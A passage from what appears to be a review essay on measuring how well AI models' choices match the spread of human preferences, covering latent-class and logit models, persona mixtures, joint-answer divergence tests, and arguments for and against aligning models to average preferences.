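where w is the list of the model's log trade-offs, μ the list of human means and Σ the matrix of human variances and covariances. It has the same weakness. With many trade-offs, a distance near zero is itself a warning, because almost no person is so close to the mean on all of them.

When each person has made only a few choices, estimates of individual trade-offs shrink towards the middle, so seeing where the model falls among them can be misleading. In the original survey of two uniform camps, about 1.5% of people pick each option once in the first question, A both times in the second and B both times in the third. These answers fit both camps equally well, so the best estimate of such a person's weights is 2 and 2. This implies a trade-off of 100 euros, the same as the model's, even though each of these people belongs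 to one of the two camps.

Shrinkage also makes people look more alike than they are. In the earlier example, people's values for a year of life had a standard deviation of $3,000, and the noise in their answers had a standard deviation of $4,000. The best estimates based on one answer per person have a standard deviation of $1,800. A model whose value is $3,000 from the mean would therefore appear to be 1.7 standard deviations away instead of 1. With the raw answers, it would appear to be 0.6 standard deviations away. The researcher should use the fitted distribution f, which separates differences between people from noise.

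The model's position may be unstable. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Llama 3.3 70B's choices implied a willingness to pay of 1,874 Hong Kong dollars for access to a hotel club, but only 864 after the researchers shortened the club's description. The human benchmark was 437. One estimate can't represent a model that varies this much, so the researcher should locate the estimate from each wording separately among the human values. Some prompts may yield no finite estimate, as happened when the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget and Gemini 3.1 Pro always picked the cheaper room.

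### New menus and pairs of answers

New menus can distinguish two camps from a single chooser, especially menus with a compromise option like the one nobody chose in the longevity example. The next table uses the original weights.

| Option | People | AI model | Chooser with the mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 euros | 39% | 31% | 24% |
| 2 weeks | 39% | 31% | 24% |
| 120 euros and 6 working days | 23% | 38% | 53% |

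The fitted weights predict that the AI model will pick the compromise 38% of the time, compared with 23% for people. If every amount doubles, the figures become 43% and 8%, because larger amounts make each camp more certain of its favourite.

The researcher must still test the AI model on the new menu, because its choices may not follow the fitted logit. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on investment choices. Adding an option that was clearly worse than another, or changing an option's position in the list, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. A model might therefore pick the compromise option at the human rate for reasons unrelated to its trade-offs, so the test needs several menus and option orders.

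Pairs of answers provide a test that needs no new questions. The table combines the question that offers 200 euros or 1 week with the one that offers 100 euros or 2 weeks.

| Answers to the two questions | People | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Money both times | 36% | 23% |
| 200 euros, then 2 weeks | 27% | 40% |
| 1 week, then 100 euros | 0.5% | 14% |
| Holiday both times | 36% | 23% |

Someone who prefers one week to 200 euros should also prefer two weeks to 100 euros, so people give the third pair of answers (one week over 200 euros, but 100 euros over two weeks) only by mistake. The AI model gives this pair 14% of the time because its answers are independent of each other.

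The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a common measure of the gap between two distributions. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Here it is 0 for each question alone and 0.085 for the pair. As with the acceptance rates for a year of life, the shares only set wide limits on how often two answers occur together. Twelve such questions have 4,096 possible sets of answers, and the 12 shares leave the probabilities of almost all these sets undetermined.

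The same thing happens in real surveys. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, simulated teachers' answers about their confidence in the classroom. The first method used an LLM fine-tuned on single questions. The second combined that LLM with a model that had learned from complete questionnaires which answers occur together. It then reweighted whole simulated questionnaires until the share of each answer was right. For countries not in the training data, both methods had an average divergence of 0.012 on single questions. On combinations of related answers, the divergence was 0.150 for the first method and 0.013 for the second.

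A low divergence on combinations is good evidence that the simulated population contains the right mixture of answers within each group of related questions, but it doesn't show that the method can predict an individual teacher's answers. The improvement did not require a very large sample. In a survey of Europeans' values, training on 1,000 linked respondents reduced the divergence on combinations from 0.042 to 0.022, while the divergence on single questions stayed at 0.054.

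Correlations between questions can serve as a simpler joint test, but the researcher has to calculate them across individuals. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning and personas as ways to make models answer the World Values Survey like demographic groups. Fine-tuning came closer to the human answers on single questions and personas came slightly closer to the human correlations, but neither reproduced the correlations well. However, the study averaged the answers within each of ten groups, such as Germans or conservatives, before calculating the correlations. Correlations calculated this way show whether groups with more support for one view also have more support for another, so treating a match as evidence about individuals would be the ecological fallacy.

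A joint test should also treat correlations as errors when they are too strong, as they were in the simulated international survey. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites another case, in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions correlated more strongly than real philosophers' answers did.

### A baseline and a ceiling

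A score on joint answers, like a digital twin's accuracy score, means little unless it is compared with a simple predictor and a human limit. In the job survey, the researcher could try to predict each person's choices in the second sitting.

| Predictor | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| AI model, asked once | 52% |
| More popular option in each question | 59% |
| The person's own answer in the first sitting | 79% |
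| More popular option in the person's camp | 87% |

The AI model scores worse than always predicting the most popular option because it picks at random in the right proportions. The score in the last row is higher than the score from using the person's own earlier answer because that answer contains noise too.

For pairs of answers, a suitable baseline draws each answer independently, in the proportions that people chose it. The AI model behaves exactly like this baseline, so its divergence of 0.085 is no evidence that it captures which answers go together. The human limit comes from randomly splitting the 400 people into two halves, whose answers would diverge by about 0.005.

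Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, applied both kinds of comparison to a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. They gave 37 LLMs the profiles of real respondents and combined several properties of the simulated answers, such as distributions and correlations, into one score. The best LLM scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that reproduces the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers, scored 0.82 using only the answers of other respondents. The real answers of the 100 people whom the models imitated scored 0.89.

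A score of 0.81 gives no reason to prefer the LLM when human data are available to fit the copula. The researchers also fitted regressions to the simulated respondents and tested them on real people. On average, these regressions predicted worse than the human mean would have, with an R² of −0.14, compared with 0.28 for regressions fitted to human data. Relationships that look right in the simulated answers may therefore fail when a researcher uses them to predict real people's answers.

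### XChoice and differences within demographic groups

Allenby and Rossi remarked in 1999 that economists often regard heterogeneity as a "statistical nuisance" (quoted in Greene, *Modeling Heterogeneity*). Methods for comparing AI and human choices still tend to leave out most of these differences between people, even when they estimate how people decide.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XChoice*, compare the weights behind decisions instead of only the decisions, an approach that economists call structural estimation. They used a survey of how 4,307 Americans divide their day between leisure, work, sleep and personal care, and other activities. LLMs received demographic descriptions of the respondents and divided the day for them. If X_i lists person i's characteristics and θ_j holds the weights for activity j, the predicted share of her day is

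s_ij = θ_jᵀX_i / Σ_k θ_kᵀX_i.

Differences between people enter only through X_i, which covers age, sex, race, education, earnings and whether the person lives with a partner. Two people with the same characteristics get the same predicted day, so any difference in their tastes counts as error. If both camps in the job survey had the same demographic make-up, this kind of analysis would measure only their average, and the AI model would pass.

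Qi and colleagues compare the human and LLM weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Claude 3.7 scored 0.78 for work, while Qwen 2.5 scored below zero for all three reported activities. A high similarity would show that the LLM's answers differ between demographic groups in much the same way as the human averages do, though not necessarily by the same amount.

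The paper sets all the weights for other activities to zero as a reference point. In the formula above, this gives other activities no time at all, although people spend an average of 349 minutes a day on them. A logit wouldn't have this problem, because an option with a utility of zero still has a positive probability. Unless the actual estimation used a different reference point, the paper's interpretation of the coefficients can't be right.

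The study also reports unusually large gaps for married respondents, but the prompt template in its appendix does not mention marital status. The LLMs may not have had this information, in which case those gaps are weak evidence of the LLMs' priorities.

### One risk-aversion parameter for people and personas

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared choices between lotteries by people in four cities with the choices of personas that had the same age, gender, education, income and city. They assumed that a reward x has the utility

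U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r),

where a higher r means more aversion to risk and zero means none. Each person's r is a constant plus an adjustment for age, gender, education and income. The table gives the average estimates.

| City | Respondents | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
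| Nanjing | 145 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

One Sydney lottery paid either 20 or 0.5 with equal probability. Using the average human risk-aversion parameter r, the lottery is worth the same as a sure payment of 7.3, compared with 1.7 using GPT-4o's r and 5.6 using o1-mini's. The paper's abstract describes both models as more risk-averse than people, but in Hong Kong o1-mini was less risk-averse than people were.

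Equal averages would show that the personas as a group take about as much risk as the sample, if the utility function is right, but not that the right personas take the risks. People with the same demographics again receive the same r, however differently they choose. Song and colleagues observe that the human estimates in some cities nearly form two peaks, while the models' estimates form one. This could mean that people belong to two camps, but it could also mean that two demographic groups differ on average, because the equation lets r vary only with demographics.

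The study also treated noise differently for personas and people. Each persona faced every lottery three times, and the researchers kept the more frequent choice, whereas each person answered once. If a persona picks the sure payment 70% of the time, the majority of three answers will be the sure payment 78% of the time. Taking the majority therefore makes the simulated respondents look more consistent than they are and removes some of the noise that the comparison should measure.

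The assumed utility function can also make r impossible to identify when random noise is added to it, a result Buchanan and Foster cite from Apesteguia and Ballester. As r grows, the difference in utility between two options can shrink towards zero, so noise largely determines the predicted choices and they move back towards 50:50. The same choice share can then correspond to two values of r. Buchanan and Foster avoid this by using a utility function that is linear in the risk parameter. Song and colleagues had nine or ten lottery choices from each respondent, so they could also have fitted a mixed logit of that kind and let r vary between people with the same demographics.

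### Weighted mixtures of personas

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, represent a community as a mixture of LLM personas:

P(community picks j) = Σ_i θ_i × P(persona i picks j).

The weights θ_i add up to 1. The formula resembles the latent-class model, with ready-made personas as the classes. When the researchers have only a region's choice shares, they fit the weights to those shares. The mix of personas then represents the differences between people, but no data linking several answers from the same person constrain it.

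The method was tested on a delivery experiment in about 900 areas of the United States, in which a new feature reduced the share of orders with same-day delivery by 0.60 percentage points. After learning from 10% of the areas, the mixture of weighted personas predicted a fall of 0.65 points in the others, while a correction model without weighted personas predicted a fall of 0.39 points. This is good evidence that the mixture can predict a change in the average in new places.

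But the human experiment in the 10% of areas had already found a fall of 0.57 points. Assuming the same effect elsewhere would have come slightly closer to the actual 0.60 than the mixture did. The human estimate from so few areas is presumably less certain, but it is the baseline the mixture has to beat. When the researchers used the first week of the experiment instead, the mixture's estimate of 0.41 points was a little better than the 0.37 from the human data alone.

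Predicting choice shares well doesn't establish that the weighted personas resemble the people in the region. In the job survey, an equal mix of two personas, one from each camp, would reproduce all three choice shares, but so would a single persona with the AI model's weights of 0.54. The mix predicts a 23% share for the compromise option and the single persona predicts 38%, so a new menu that includes it could distinguish them. Shares from many regions with different menus and populations may also help, if the researcher is right about how the personas differ between regions.

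In a separate study, Zhang and colleagues could link each customer's answers across several choices between four online stores and a physical one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same option as the individual customer 42.8% of the time with no information about her and 42.4% with a basic profile. Agreement rose to 52.4% when the prompt included seven of her earlier choices. The model could use the evidence of her tastes in those choices, but the profile did not provide such evidence. However, the researchers estimated demand with a logit that had one set of weights for all customers, so a close match with those estimates would again be a match with the pooled weights.

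## Whether the average human is the right standard

An average that describes nobody can still be sensible to act on. In the longevity example, half the people cared mainly about longevity and half mainly about income. The average weights lead to the compromise, option C, which nobody picked. But C is worth 0.6 to everyone, so two people, one from each half, get a total of 1.2 from it, compared with 1.0 from A or B. If both have to live with the same option, and a unit of utility counts the same for each of them, C is the best choice.

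If each person can have their own favourite, the total rises to 1.8 and there is no reason to choose C. Whether the average describes people is a question of fact, but whether an AI should act on it also depends on whether people must share one outcome and how we compare one person's gain with another's loss.

### The case for the average

Some decisions need a single policy. A town can't have a different speed limit for each driver, and a chatbot needs a default answer length for users it knows nothing about. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the usual theoretical argument for averaging in such cases, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the AI and every person satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, that all the people have the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers x to y whenever everyone does. Harsanyi's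 theorem then implies that the AI's utility is a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a risk-neutral chooser who is equally likely to be any person in the group. His unanimity condition rules out a representative like Kirman's, who preferred the situation that everyone represented liked less.

The best reply is that an LLM rarely needs one policy for everyone, because it answers each user separately and can easily give different people different answers. Training may not preserve even the preferences that all annotators share. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a reward model, which scores responses for training, can rank response A below response B even when every annotator prefers A. This can happen when the score is a weighted sum of fixed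 features, because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once.

Averaging also reduces noise. In the earlier example about the value of a year of life, the group mean predicted a person's valuation with a typical error of $3,000, compared with $4,000 for her own single answer. But averaging over people also removes their disagreement, which isn't necessary to reduce noise, because one person's repeated answers can be averaged instead. If the errors are independent, the mean of just two answers from her has a typical error of about $2,800, which is lower than the group mean's.

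Another argument is that a model need not copy human inconsistency. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated that people choose against their own preferences about 15% of the time, and an AI that did the same would serve them worse. This is a good reason not to require a model to be as inconsistent as people, but a weaker reason to average across people, since a model could also follow each person's own preferences consistently.

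### What a single policy cannot remove

Suppose that person i would like a policy set at θ_i, and that a policy set at x costs her (x − θ_i)². Let μ be the mean of everyone's ideal settings. We can write x − θ_i as (x − μ) + (μ − θ_i), square it and average over people. The cross term disappears because deviations from the mean average zero, which leaves

average loss = (x − μ)² + Var(θ).

The best single policy is therefore the mean, and it leaves a loss equal to the variance of people's preferences. Better data can bring x closer to μ but can't reduce the variance. Only treating people differently from one another can avoid that part of the loss.

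Take an office where some people want a temperature of 19 degrees and the others want 23.

| Temperature | Loss to people who want 19 | Loss to people who want 23 | Average, equal camps | Average, 80% want 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 for all | 0 | 16 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 19.8 for all | 0.64 | 10.24 | 5.44 | 2.56 |
| 21 for all | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 19 or 23, as each prefers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If half of a group wants a temperature of 19 degrees and the other half wants 23, the mean is 21, which nobody wants. When loss is measured as the squared distance from each person's preferred temperature, choosing the mean still halves the total loss compared with giving one camp its way. If 80% want 19 degrees and 20% want 23, the mean is 19.8, and the 20% bear four fifths of the remaining loss.

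Tailoring a choice to each group accounts only for the differences between groups. Suppose the office has two floors of equal size, and three quarters of the people on one floor want 19 degrees while three quarters on the other want 23. Setting each floor to its mean preference, 20 or 22 degrees, lowers the average loss only from 4 to 3. An AI that adapts to people's demographic group has the same limitation if most disagreement is within groups.

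The argument also depends on squared loss, which makes large errors disproportionately bad. If the loss were the distance from a person's ideal, the best single policy would be the median. If all temperatures more than a degree from a person's ideal were equally intolerable, 21 degrees would satisfy no one, while either camp's ideal would satisfy half the office.

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) compared a single reward model with personalised ones on simulated users who had different objectives. In a robot-arm task, the single model predicted 55% of users' preferences correctly and the personalised ones about 93%. In a driving task, the single model predicted 70% correctly and the personalised ones 79% to 85%. The researchers built the disagreement into the simulation, so the size of these gains is weak evidence about real users.

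### The case against the average

An assistant acts for one person, so it can avoid most of the loss from applying the same policy to everyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant learns and respects that person's values without assuming it knows them for certain, and lets the person make hard choices between incomparable options.

A defender of the average can reply that it is still the best first guess about a stranger under squared loss, and that the assistant can move away from it as it learns more. An assistant also should not personalise everything. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it should refuse to harm others on its user's behalf, and Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

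Averaging utilities, unlike counting votes, can favour a minority with strong preferences. Another objection, that minorities always lose, therefore applies to a majority-follower, which GPT-5.4 resembled in the life-story study, but not to averaging. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer response 2, giving it a reward of 1 and response 1 a reward of 0.5. The other 10% find response 2 offensive and give it −10, but also give response 1 a reward of 0.5. Response 2 wins 56% of comparisons, but averaging favours response 1, whose average reward is 0.5 compared with −0.1 for response 2.

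That reply protects only minorities who care more than the majority does. Suppose 20% of people dissent in each of eleven decisions and everyone cares equally. The average loss is the same whether one group loses all eleven times or the losses rotate so that each person loses about twice. Anyone who thinks this difference matters needs a standard that depends on how losses are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the equal response and 3 for the unequal one.

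The objection from comparability applies even to the choice of C. If we double the utilities of the half who favour longevity, their choices stay the same, but the total for one person from each half becomes 1.9 for A and 1.8 for C, so A is now best. We can't determine which scale is right from either person's choices between the options.

Researchers often set the scale by assuming that everyone's answers are equally noisy. In a logit model, someone who picks A 95% of the time then has a utility difference of ln(95/5), or 2.9, while someone who picks B 60% of the time has a difference of 0.4. The first person's preference therefore counts about seven times as much. She may care more about the decision, or she may have read the question more carefully.

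Response times could help to tell these apart. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, model a decision as evidence that builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold b. The utility difference v determines how fast it builds up on average. The probability of choosing the better option is

1 / (1 + e^(−2bv)),

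so choices alone reveal only the product of b and v. Strong preferences also produce quick answers, which makes it possible to estimate b and the average of v separately, even if each anonymous person answers only once.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 98 people's choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared its estimate of the average weights with the average of weights fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity was about 0.998, versus 0.993 to 0.994 for a logit that ignored response times. The gain was small because the logit already did well. The method also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious person with a strong preference could appear nearly indifferent. It therefore replaces the assumption of equal noise with one of equal caution, which may be easier to test.

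### Training one policy for people with different rewards

Shirali and colleagues ask how developers could train a single model to serve people who disagree. In their setting, each person has a type u, and r(y; u) is that type's reward from response y. A person of type u prefers y₂ to y₁ with probability σ(r(y₂; u) − r(y₁; u)), where σ is the logistic function used in the logit model.

The aim is to maximise the average reward over all types, minus a penalty of strength β for departing from a reference model, usually the model before this training. The best policy then follows the earlier formula for post-training, multiplying the reference model's odds of one response over another by e^(r̄/β), where r̄ is now the first response's advantage in average reward. In the example with three types of reader, long and short summaries have an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones 1. If the reference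 model uses each length equally often and β is 1, the best policy writes long summaries 37% of the time, short ones 37% and medium ones 26%. Every reader gets the same proportions, so someone who wants a long summary is as likely to get a short one as a long one.

A logit model can fit every individual's choices and still not fit the population's. Suppose half the people assign rewards of 4, 2 and 0 to responses X, Y and Z, and the other half are indifferent among them.

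| Comparison | First half | Indifferent half | Population | Single logit fitted to the first two rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 88% | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| Y over Z | 88% | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| X over Z | 98% | 50% | 74% | 83% |

As in the earlier example of three rankings, a single logit chooser's odds of choosing X over Z equal the odds of X over Y multiplied by the odds of Y over Z, which here gives about 5 to 1. The population's odds are lower because the indifferent half chooses X over Z only 50% of the time. Collecting more data would not remove this misfit.

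Shirali and colleagues target the average partly because people's comparisons of responses don't fully determine their rewards. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards leaves her choices unchanged, so a rule for combining people's rewards should rank the responses in the same order after any such addition. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) does this.

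In the example from Halpern and colleagues, adding 3 to both rewards of the people who get 1 from the unequal response makes the product 10 for the equal response and 12 for the unequal one. This reverses the ranking, although nobody's choices change. The ranking also reverses under a rule that favours whoever is worst off.

This is a limitation of the data, not a moral argument against equality. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of types and optimise any such objective. For egalitarian objectives, the conditions must include a common zero point for people's rewards, which can't be determined from comparisons.

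DPO, as explained earlier, can miss the average reward. Shirali and colleagues offer a partial correction when some comparisons come in pairs from the same person. If Δ_u is the difference in reward between two responses for type u, and Δ̄ is its average, then

average of σ(Δ_u) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) × Var(Δ_u).

Ordinary DPO keeps only the first term. The paired comparisons provide an estimate of the variance, so the method can include the second term. The result is still an approximation, and it gets worse as people disagree more.

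An exact method requires every type to judge every comparison, and it learns only from those on which all types agree. The odds that they all prefer y₂, rather than all preferring y₁, are

e^(Δ₁) × e^(Δ₂) × … = e^(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …),

so unanimous comparisons reveal the sum of the differences in reward, and hence the average. But when everyone is close to indifferent, three types agree only 25% of the time and ten types 0.2%. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly from such data must discard the disagreements if it is to converge on the right answer. Developers can avoid this waste by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores and using them to relabel the data, but they then have to know or infer each person's type.

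The researchers tested the exact method by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on chatbot conversations relabelled by three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, medium or short texts. The trained policy agreed with the true average reward in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. To build the training data, they resampled the simulated judgments of each comparison until all three types agreed. The experiment supports the theory but leaves out the method's main practical difficulty, which is that real annotators can't supply unlimited new judgments.

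When each label is linked to the person who gave it, a developer can also choose whom to favour. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that training can reach any weighted average of people's preferences if the developer can weight each person's labels separately. If the labels are anonymous, training can reach at most one set of preferences, whichever questions the developer asks.

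Shirali and colleagues advise against using the trained policy to elicit or represent people's aggregate preferences, even when a method estimates the average correctly. They regard the policy as a tool for making decisions. They think the compromise is often worth training, but they reject the inference that a good compromise describes people.

### The critique of preference aggregation

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making aggregate preferences the target at all. They point out that the answers researchers collect may not measure what matters. For example, most users might say they would enjoy an LLM that generates copyrighted stories. Averaging these answers may measure enjoyment well, but it leaves out the claims of copyright holders, who might deserve a veto. If most annotators don't notice certain forms of discrimination, the average will also understate the harm. In such cases,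 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most affected, or even all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

They also argue that people's utilities may not be comparable, that no system could compute what would best satisfy everyone's preferences, and that no developer has an incentive to build one that tries. The arguments about computation and incentives are strong against a single AI that plans for all of humanity, but have little force against a company that averages users' ratings to choose a default answer length.

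Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a contractualist alternative, in which AI systems follow norms that the people affected have negotiated for each role, or would agree to, as self-driving cars follow the rules of the road. In response to the worry that people won't agree, they argue that developers can use norms people would hypothetically accept, that people can use separate systems when their choices hardly affect others, and that norms are easier to agree on than a complete ranking of outcomes. They accept that disagreement is more dangerous when one person's AI substantially harms others. Predicting hypothetical agreement also requires knowing what different people would reject, which an average answer doesn't show.

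Later work answers parts of this critique. Halpern and colleagues treat aggregation as a choice among voting rules, which at least makes the value judgments explicit. One of their options, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of responses that does at least as well as any alternative in head-to-head comparisons. The rule doesn't compare utilities between people, and its worst-case loss of average utility is about as small as any method can guarantee from anonymous comparisons. However, that guarantee assumes that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so judging the result still requires comparing utilities between people.

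The survey doesn't settle whether preferences are the right thing to aggregate. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the critique in *Full-Stack Alignment*, arguing that preferences mix lasting values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads, and omit people's reasons. They propose "thick models of value" that represent these distinctions, but concede that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. For now, developers who want to act on more than average preferences have better methods for representing disagreement than for representing reasons.

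How closely a model has to match people, and whether the average is enough, therefore depends on its use.

| Use | Level of match needed | Is the average enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a population mean | Item-mean fidelity on new questions, for the same mix of people | Yes, because the mean is the target |
| Setting a public rule | Accurate average utilities on a defensible common scale, and the distribution of gains and losses | Only if one rule must cover everyone and the losses to minorities are acceptable |
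| Simulating a population | Distributional fidelity, including which answers occur together in the same person | No |
| Acting for a person | Individual fidelity on the choices the AI will make for her | Only as a first guess, until the AI learns what she wants |
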